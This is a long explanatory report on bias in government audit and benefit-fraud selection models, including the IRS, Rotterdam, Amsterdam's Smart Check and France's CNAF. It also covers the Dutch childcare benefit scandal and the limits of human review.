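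The IRS has also tried to repair its data. It told TIGTA that missing Social Security numbers for parents, particularly Black and Hispanic fathers and Hispanic mothers, had probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers. The IRS and the Social Security Administration filled in many of the missing numbers, mostly for mothers. Fathers' numbers are still often missing, so the repair helps single fathers least. The gaps are more common for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

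### Monitoring by race

The IRS estimates race from names and addresses, using the same BIFSG method as the outside researchers but with six racial and ethnic categories. It planned to wait until the audits closed before estimating the race of the taxpayers it had selected. Waiting makes sense for comparing what the audits found, but the agency could compare selection rates as soon as the audits opened.

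TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing disparities by race or any other characteristic. Officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar audit risk. To test whether they do, the IRS would need to know how much each racial group underreports, including people it doesn't audit, and TIGTA found it unclear how the agency would measure this. Random audits could provide an estimate, as they did for Elzayn and colleagues. In May 2025 the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, "consistent with law and regulation", but it did not commit to narrowing the gap by any particular amount.

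GAO had raised a related problem in 2024. The IRS counts unanswered letters as errors and uses past results to plan its work, so it may schedule more audits of people who are simply hard to reach by post, such as those who move often.

GAO made six recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. It promised to analyse selected cases for demographic inequity by September 2025, and to write guidance by January 2026 on using equity research when planning audits. It also said that the new processes it began in January 2023 for reviewing its selection algorithms could take three to four years to put fully in place. By December 2025 the IRS had implemented two of 16 recommendations in three GAO reports, including this one, according to GAO's 2026 report on AI at the agency. At least four of the six on refundable credits were therefore still outstanding.

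### Audits above $400,000 rise, then fall

The IRS used the 2022 money to hire, and its plan for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, put high earners and complex returns first. The results appear in an August 2026 TIGTA report, and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) sets out the report's figures.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
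| Individual audits started, income above $400,000 | About 35,000 | About 58,000 | About 43,000 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Additional tax proposed by examiners | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Examination and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |

Audits of people above the income threshold rose by about two-thirds in a year, while the number of examination and collection staff rose by about a third. This is good evidence that the IRS can quickly shift audits toward higher earners when it has the money and instructions to do so.

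Large partnerships were another of the law's priorities, yet the number of partnership audits started fell by two-thirds in fiscal 2024, while the IRS was still growing. TIGTA attributed the overall decline to several causes, including a reorganisation, staff moves, training delays and, later, the 2025 job cuts. Hiring and training people to audit complicated businesses takes more than a year, even with a larger budget.

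Staffing cuts reduced the total IRS workforce from about 103,000 in January 2025 to 77,000 in May, according to TIGTA (2025). The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening new audits from March until the fiscal year ended in September because it didn't know what resources it would have. By 10 January 2026, the examination and collection staff had shrunk further, to 17,517, fewer than before the hiring began.

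High-income audits in fiscal 2025 were still above their 2023 level, but that year included several months before the cuts. The IRS opened 34 criminal investigations into abusive tax schemes in fiscal 2025, down from 92 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Criminal Tax Scheme Probes Plummet as Trump IRS Priorities Shift* (2025).

The revenue figures are harder to interpret because audits can take years to close. Much of the $10.0 billion in 2024 probably came from audits that began before the hiring, and many of the high-income audits started in 2024 had probably not yet produced revenue in 2025. Departing staff may have left some of those cases unfinished, which would reduce revenue straight away, but one year's receipts aren't enough to measure what the 2024 audits were worth.

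Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, because most of it comes from collecting tax that the IRS already knows people owe. Much of this work is automated. The IRS sent about 3.2 million automated collection notices to individuals in 2025, after sending none in fiscal 2023, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. These notices do not detect underreporting, which accounts for $539 billion of the $696 billion in tax that the IRS projects people did not pay voluntarily and on time for 2022.

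### Whether audits shifted towards poorer people

Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal 2025, and 27% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. Most coverage of the reversal relies on these two figures. The similar declines show that the IRS started fewer audits both overall and of high earners, but not that it shifted audits from the rich to the poor.

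The published numbers also conflict. Taxgirl reports about 329,000 audits at incomes of $400,000 or less in fiscal 2024 and 264,000 in fiscal 2025. With high-income audits added, the total fell by about 21%, not 30%, which reverses the direction of the shift.

| Individual audits started | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025, using the reported counts | Fiscal 2025, if the total fell 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
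| Above $400,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| $400,000 or less | 329,000 | 264,000 | 228,000 |
| Total | 387,000 | 307,000 | 271,000 |
| Share above $400,000 | 15.0% | 14.0% | 15.9% |

The high earners' share of audits fell slightly if the reported counts are right, but rose slightly if the 30% figure is. *Tax Enforcement Weakened After Trump Job Cuts, IRS Data Shows*, a Reuters story reposted by The Jackpot, cites the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the IRS, for the claim that the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the year before. That is closer to the 116,000 implied by a 30% fall than to the 80,000 implied by the counts, but it may include business audits, so it doesn't settle which figure is right.

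Even a perfect count of audits above and below $400,000 would leave most of the question of who gets audited unanswered, because the lower group includes both a cleaner earning $15,000 and a lawyer earning $390,000. The published totals are consistent with either a rise or a fall in EITC claimants' share of individual audits. If the IRS had started 87,000 EITC audits in both years, about the number TIGTA found for fiscal 2024, that share would have risen from 22% to 28%. If the IRS had instead halved those audits again in the second year, the share would have fallen to 14%.

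Detecting a shift would require the audit rate (audits divided by returns filed) for each income band in the same tax year, measured after the IRS has had time to open most of its audits. The rates should separate EITC claimants from other people with similar incomes, and audits by letter from in-person examinations. A racial comparison would need the same rates by estimated race. Counts of closed audits can't replace these rates. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*, but many of them must have begun in earlier years.

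Some signs point to a shift towards cheaper audits. By spring 2025 the IRS had lost 31% of its revenue agents, who do the more complex audits, but only 10% of its tax examiners, according to ThinkAdvisor's *IRS Lost 31% of Tax Auditors in DOGE Downsizing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). Examiners in the field proposed $19.1 billion in additional tax in fiscal 2025, down from $24.1 billion two years earlier, while the amount proposed in mail audits rose in 2025 from $6 billion to $7.7 billion. Low earners have historically received many of the mail audits, but the IRS moved much of this work away from the EITC in 2024, so a larger role for mail audits doesn't prove that more of them went to low earners.

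Budget cuts and politics could both push the IRS back towards checking credit claims. The agency used up the last of the 2022 law's enforcement money in December 2025. Its estimated enforcement spending for fiscal 2026 is $5.1 billion, 29% less than the year before. CFO Brew reports that the House Appropriations Committee has advanced a fiscal 2027 budget that would cut almost $1.4 billion more, and that the Treasury has recommended cutting another 2,000 IRS employees, mostly in enforcement.

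The official rate of improper payments across refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The timing alone is weak evidence that the 2024 cut in EITC audits caused the rise, because the rate covers several credits and estimates based on random audits may describe returns from before the cut.

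### More AI, fewer people to run it

The IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, compared with 10 in August 2022, according to GAO. But the IRS began 84 of the 126 after May 2022, so the other 42 were already under way when it published the list of 10. On this count, the number of uses roughly tripled. Some of those 42 had not yet been added to the list, and agencies may leave sensitive uses and some research off their public lists.

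| Main purpose, June 2025 | In development | In operation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal efficiency | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Tax compliance and fraud | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Taxpayer services | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| All uses | 77 | 49 | 126 |

Most of the compliance tools scan large numbers of returns or fraud reports and produce a risk score or recommendation, and an official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation. GAO found two fraud tools that make decisions without waiting for a person. One pauses a refund if the return may involve identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS flagged as at risk of identity theft. A few other tools that look for the riskiest returns are listed under internal efficiency, so 43 is not a complete count of the systems that affect whom the IRS checks.

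Much less is known about what these tools predict. GAO describes them by purpose, such as finding particular kinds of fraud, criminal behaviour or noncompliance in different groups of taxpayers. These descriptions don't show whether a tool ranks people by the chance of an error or by the amount of unpaid tax, a choice that can greatly affect which income groups it selects. GAO published details of 57 uses in a supplement, but the IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Outsiders therefore can't work out who is likely to face more audits.

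Between 2017 and 2024 the IRS started about six AI tools a year for compliance and fraud, and the rapid growth in its AI tools for internal efficiency coincided with the 2022 funding. The loss of auditors therefore did not start the spread of AI at the agency, but the official case for AI did become stronger as staff left. In August 2025 the Treasury's chief information officer told the department's technology staff that "reflexive AI usage" was now expected of them.

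But the cuts also removed many of the people who build and oversee these systems. The research division lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff and paused or dropped support for 10 of its 11 projects. The team that oversees AI use across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors.

GAO warned that without enough staff, the IRS might deploy AI systems without being able to ensure they are used responsibly. The IRS's inventory of these systems was already incomplete. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency, and the inventory omitted several AI tools that IRS officials said contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases.

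## Benefit-fraud models examined from the inside

The IRS blacks out its selection rules, so researchers in the United States have had to build imitations of its models. In Europe, journalists and campaigners have obtained some of the real models. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and its partners sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both its code and its trained model. The models outsiders know best therefore come from unusually open agencies and may not be typical of those that remain secret.

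### What Rotterdam released

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model to rank them by the chance that they were breaking the benefit rules, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Investigators checked bank statements in some cases and visited homes in others, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

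Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED received the source code, the list of inputs, the city's evaluations and, after months of negotiation, the model used in 2020 and 2021. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but released it by accident when it sent the journalists a web file with charts of each input. The code behind the charts contained the individual records, without names.

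Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine that combined 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees produced a score between 0 and 1. The 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language ability.

Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' personal judgements. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the system recorded a 1 if a caseworker wrote anything in a certain comment field and a 0 if the field was empty, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The manual for caseworkers didn't mention that the model would use their notes.

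The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. It had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in themed checks, such as all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those investigated at random. The label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

This mixture creates the selective labels problem, since a group can look riskier just because the city had better tips about it. Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the data were under 27, while about 880 would have matched the share of young people on welfare. Age was still the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

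### Moving one person up the list

To show how the model worked, the journalists took the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed a few details at a time until it became that of "Sara", an invented single mother. They ranked the profile among 30,000 recipients, with 30,000 as the highest risk. Anyone above 27,000 was in the top tenth and likely to face an investigation. The man started at 16,815.

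| Change | Places moved | New rank | Rise in score, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 | 0.41 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 | 0.45 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 | 0.48 |

The last column is calculated from the ranks. Lighthouse Reports did not have the real scores, so it generated 30,000 from a bell curve with the average and spread the city had given it. Most people on such a curve are close to the middle, so a small rise in score moves a person past thousands of others there but far fewer near the top. Money trouble moved Sara the fewest places, but it raised her score at least as much as any other change.

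The size of each step also depends on the order in which the journalists made the changes. In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines which question comes next, so having children may raise a woman's score and have little effect on a man's. Adding the children before changing the sex could have changed the size of both steps.

They repeated the exercise for "Yusef", an invented migrant from Iraq. Speaking Arabic but not Dutch moved the typical man up 3,396 places. Living with roommates in a neighbourhood with many migrants added 5,245, and a caseworker's doubt that he would find work added 3,290. These details, none of which is evidence of a broken rule, put him at 28,746, also in the top tenth.

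### Which groups the Rotterdam model flagged

Two invented people can't show how the model treated groups, so Lighthouse Reports ran all the records in the training data through it. It counted a person as flagged if the score was in the top tenth. Let d be 1 for a flagged person and G be 1 for a member of the group. The simpler of its two tests asks whether

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

This compares women with men as they are, including any differences in age or language. The stricter test holds those other characteristics, C, constant:

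P(flagged | in the group, C) = P(flagged | not in the group, C)

The journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to female in one and male in the other, and ran the model on both. Any difference in scores between the copies comes from the model's use of sex.

The two tests can give quite different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the flagged group as in the data as a whole. When the journalists changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the parents' over-representation therefore came from things that go along with having children, such as past relationships.

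The pattern was the opposite for sex. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but the difference grew to almost 0.02 when the journalists changed only sex. Other characteristics of the women in the data were lowering their scores. In the stricter test, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

Language had a larger effect. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when the journalists set everyone in the data to poor Dutch as when they set everyone to good Dutch. People struggling financially were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who were not, although that comparison did not hold other characteristics constant. The effects could also add up. When the journalists gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times the share it flagged when they made everyone a single Dutch man.

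Some of these artificial people, such as a pensioner with a toddler, would rarely exist in real life, and a model can behave oddly on combinations of characteristics that were not in its training data. The journalists tried to limit this problem by following more than 130 rules about which inputs go together, and they got mostly similar results on a second, computer-generated population.

### Whether Rotterdam flagged the right people

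None of this shows that the model was wrong about the groups it flagged, because young people or parents might break the reporting rules more often. To find out, the journalists needed to know which people in the training data had broken a rule and which the city had picked at random. The city would not release either piece of information.

According to the city's evaluations, the model performed 50% better overall than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, about 315 of every 1,000 people the model selected would have a violation, compared with 210 if people were chosen at random. The other 685 would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the model's accuracy curve and called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the model found 105 more violations per 1,000 investigations,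 but it is a poor result for a system that needed 315 facts about each person.

Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city's code included a check for over-representation by age, sex, neighbourhood and relationship status. The city said it never ran this check, though it ran similar ones. It changed the inputs four times before giving up. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had also examined the city's algorithms in 2021, and the city accepted all the recommendations, according to the office's report *gekleurde technologie*.

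The city suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists published anything. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use since early 2022. According to the entry, the city stopped developing a replacement because it couldn't rule out bias linked to nationality or origin. Agencies write the register's descriptions, and this one states that the algorithm did not process age, which is hard to reconcile with the model file, where age was the most important input.

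### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications and select those to investigate. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of the cases it investigated. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them without objecting.

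Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, compared with about 7% in their ordinary work.

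Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for each group, which Rotterdam had withheld. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| Original Smart Check model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
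| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes.

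Dividing the second row by the third shows that staff had judged 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. With rates that far apart, no useful model could make all four rows equal.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, shown in the second row. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear the same amount of it. By this measure, the original model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff had reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants.

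To correct this, the city changed how much each old case counted in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff had judged 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones worth investigating. The 60 and the 40 would each be weighted to count as 50 cases, and so would the remaining applicants in each group, giving both groups a rate of 50%. An input that only stands in for nationality would then no longer help the model predict whom staff had judged worth investigating.

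The method worked on the old applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But it also widened two gaps that the city had not been looking for, one between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants (the last row of the table) and one between parents and other people. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

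### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

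The model produced the extra flags because the city had trained it on files in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, which left its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the threshold would have fixed that problem, but that the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may explain part of the 22% difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, that difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The real numbers may have been larger or smaller, but a pilot of this size is a weak test of fairness between groups. The city treated the earlier, equal result as settled when it decided to go ahead.

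A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected long before. It persuaded the city to drop inputs such as age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

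The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* lists Smart Check as out of use but still carries the city's earlier claims that the model was fairer and more accurate than its staff. Applications went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Ending the pilot therefore left a biased process in place, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

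Amsterdam's data are unusually good, but Smart Check predicted whether staff thought an application deserved investigation, not whether the applicant was entitled to money. The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. An apparent mistake by the model could therefore be a mistake by staff.

### France: a model built on random checks

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, runs a much larger system. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month and have used a new model to help choose whom to check since January 2026. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the agency built the model. CNAF published the model's code that same month, having earlier refused to release the code for the version in use at the time of the refusal.

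CNAF avoided Rotterdam's main technical mistake. It trained its model on 12,000 files that it had picked at random and checked, so the training data don't depend on earlier suspicions. It also kept the model unchanged for several years instead of retraining it on the cases the model selects. The model predicts overpayments of at least €600 that lasted six months or more, which 18% of the random files contained.

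The model is a logistic regression, in which each fact about a household raises or lowers the estimated chance of a large overpayment by a fixed weight:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here, a sets the starting level, each x is a fact such as whether the household receives a certain benefit, and each b is that fact's weight. The odds ratio is e^b. If a fact had an odds ratio of 2, it would raise a household with an 18% chance of a large overpayment from odds of 0.22 to 0.44, or a chance of 30.5%. Anyone can read these weights directly, which is impossible with the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model.

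CNAF removed sex, address and nationality before building the model, along with records of earlier checks and of how often people contacted their benefit office. It kept sensitive information if the benefit rules gave a reason why it might lead to errors. The model uses 17 inputs for the period before France began filling in income declarations automatically. The score rises if a person receives the minimum income benefit or the top-up for low-paid workers, or has a child over 19. An income above one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it.

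In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to order an end to the scoring. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), which contains their latest arguments, relies heavily on a study by CNAF statisticians. The study, which covers all claimants in 2024 and both the old and new models, found that people who receive housing aid, the minimum income, support for single parents or an allowance for a disabled child were over-represented in the top 5% of scores. CNAF had earlier told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

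CNAF replies that the study isn't reliable evidence of discrimination because the offices check far fewer than 5% of households on the basis of the score. In 2024 they checked about 166,000, or 1.2%. The claimants answer that almost all the checked households come from that top 5%, so the imbalance is unlikely to disappear among them. Their argument is reasonable, though the imbalance at the very top could be larger or smaller than the study found.

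The agency also concedes that its targeting reaches low-income households more than better-off ones "par construction", or by design, though it says households with no income are targeted less. This is unsurprising because people with low incomes receive more benefits, and the amounts depend on more facts that can change. CNAF adds that selecting people at random, or by the largest sums, would put pressure on different people. The American simulations support this point, since predicting the chance of an error above a threshold led to audits of different income groups than predicting the error's size.

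CNAF removed sex from the model, but in a brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers, the claimants argue that targeting single parents amounts to sex discrimination. The French ombudsman also told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm discriminates, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The trade union federation Solidaires (2026) said the written stage of the case would end in January 2026, with a hearing expected in the spring.

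CNAF's use of the system may grow. Automatic income declarations should make many older checks unnecessary, so CNAF expects to move staff to checks chosen by the model and to serious fraud. In an April 2026 press kit, CNAF presented the new model as a more transparent way to target checks.

### Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency would not release the model it used to choose which claims to check for a benefit paid to parents staying home with a sick child. So in 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed 2017 records that a government inspectorate had collected. They reported that the system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. The records included some people chosen at random, which makes the Swedish evidence on wrongful selection stronger than Rotterdam's.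 The agency said its system complied with Swedish law.

Amnesty International had less information about Denmark's models. Its report *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes a benefits authority that used up to 60 models, including one to find people who claimed as single but might be living with a partner and another that looked at ties to foreign countries. Amnesty received partly redacted documents, and the authorities refused its request for a joint audit. It could show that some models relied on facts closely connected to origin or to unusual living arrangements, but not how much more often they flagged any group or how often the flags were right.

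The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions internally tested a model that flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the test had found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model recommended for investigation. The test did not cover race or sex. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because a person makes the final decision.

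In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims benefit-fraud models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers. It said the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

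The October answer doesn't rule out a role for models in deciding whose claims get checked. Because of the word "directly", it would be consistent with a model that sends doubtful claims to an official, who then refers them to investigators. It would also be consistent with a model that picks claims for accuracy reviews, which the department treats separately from fraud investigations. In November 2026 MPs learned of a live test of a model for case reviews.

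### The defence that a human decides

All these agencies point out that a person decides whether someone loses money. This is an important safeguard against wrong outcomes, but it doesn't affect who gets checked. In Rotterdam, the city invited the people with the highest scores to an interview unless it had investigated them recently. Staff used their judgement only after the model had determined who would face questions about their private life.

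In France, local staff choose which cases to check from lists sorted by risk score. CNAF argues that staff do not see the scores, but anyone who works down a sorted list is still following them. According to minutes cited by La Quadrature du Net, the agency's ethics committee noted in November 2025 that staff check files in the top 1% almost exhaustively. Minutes published by CNAF (2025) describe the real freedom of staff in using the tool as a central question.

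The claimants argue that the score counts as a decision under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based only on automated processing. They cite a 2023 ruling in which the EU's top court treated a credit score as such a decision. CNAF says the decision comes later, when a member of staff opens a check.

Amsterdam had the most thorough human review. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second carried out the investigation, and someone from another department decided on the benefit. The city also gave staff written instructions and training to keep them from trusting the model too much. These steps could catch some applications flagged by mistake, but they were much less likely to catch those the model wrongly passed over, because unflagged applications went through ordinary processing unless an employee there raised a doubt.

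Whether reviewers correct a score depends on what else they know. Some of the best evidence comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a US hotline where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A software fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

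But the hotline staff also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child. Someone reviewing a flagged benefit claim may have only the records that produced the score, and so have less reason to disagree with it. Although the hotline study is good evidence that human review can work, it is weaker evidence that it works in benefit offices.

Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners tend to rely too much on risk scores and look for patterns they already know, and that agencies should test how staff use a tool as well as its accuracy. An agency could run an inexpensive test by mixing randomly chosen files with the flagged ones without telling reviewers which were which. If reviewers sent nearly as large a share of the random files on to investigation as of the flagged ones, their judgement would not be filtering out much.

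Human review also adds the reviewers' own errors. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers' mistakes affected different groups from the original model's, so combining human review with the model would not necessarily have cancelled out the errors of either. The city learned this only because it had tested its staff by the same standard as the model, which agencies rarely do.

### How these cases compare with the American tax studies

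Random audits allowed the American researchers to check whether the groups audited more often also made more errors. The European investigators usually had better access to the model, but much worse information about who had made errors. They could show exactly which facts raised a score, but mostly could not show whether the groups with high scores made more errors.

Many agencies don't record ethnic origin, so even one with otherwise suitable data may be unable to compare groups directly. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a bias-detection tool meant for such cases. It can find clusters of people whom a model treats differently without data on their origin. Someone still has to work out who the people in a cluster are and whether the difference is justified.

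For most of the groups it flagged, Rotterdam already had the data to tell whether they really broke the rules more often. It had investigated some people at random, and it knew their age, sex and family status as well as what the investigations had found. It could have compared violation rates among, say, parents and non-parents in that sample. The sample may have been too small to do this for the youngest recipients.

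France is even better placed. About 600 of CNAF's 12,000 randomly selected files should fall in the top 5% of scores. If half of those households were headed by single parents, the agency could estimate the share with a large overpayment in each group to within about six percentage points. It would need to score each file with a version of the model trained on the other files, as Elzayn and colleagues did with tax returns. CNAF could also use these files to see how many households without a large overpayment the model wrongly ranks near the top, and whether single parents are over-represented among them. The study before the Conseil d'État compares only which households receive high scores.

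## Courts and official inquiries: what happened to people wrongly suspected

Judges and official inquiries can demand the emails, budget papers and legal advice that agencies keep from researchers. These records can show what officials wanted from a system, and testimony shows how it affected the people it flagged. The best-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax authority pushed thousands of families into debt over small or nonexistent faults.

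### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks afterwards whether the amount was right. Parents pay the rest themselves and must be able to prove they did.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored benefit applications with a self-learning model. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave no reasons for its scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents living legally in the Netherlands can receive the benefit, so the tax authority needed to know whether they had a right of residence, not their nationality.

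The regulator also found that officials had used nationality to look for organised fraud, and that the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens years after it should have deleted them. It fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 for a separate blacklist of some 270,000 people suspected of fraud. These findings show that nationality affected who was selected for checks, but not how many extra checks it caused.

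Parents also came under suspicion by means other than the model. Special teams investigated childcare agencies that they suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them. Officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were at fault.

The authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother owes the remaining €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,500. She has shown that the childcare agency received €11,500, or about 96% of the bill. A proportional rule would let her keep the same share of the benefit and repay about €417, whereas the authority's reading required her to repay the full €10,000.

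The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this rule until October 2019, so parents had little to gain from suing. They had to produce contracts, invoices and bank statements, and the authority often didn't tell them which document was missing. It refused ordinary repayment plans to people it labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later.

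The inquiry also revealed a financial motive. In 2013, after news that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher enforcement, and the government expected the extra work to pay for itself by stopping or reclaiming benefits. In the example above, the all-or-nothing rule brings in 24 times as much as the proportional one from the same small fault, so an agency with a recovery target has an obvious reason to prefer it. The target doesn't prove that officials knew the claims were unfair, but some had heard warnings. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the authority, was among the officials who objected early, and she now runs the compensation scheme as a junior minister.

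### What compensation has cost

About 70,000 people have applied for compensation and the government has recognised 44,000 as victims, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, an October 2026 interview with Palmen. The budget is approaching €12 billion, though the government has not yet spent all of it. Recognised parents have received a first payment, generally of at least €30,000, and can claim more for further damage.

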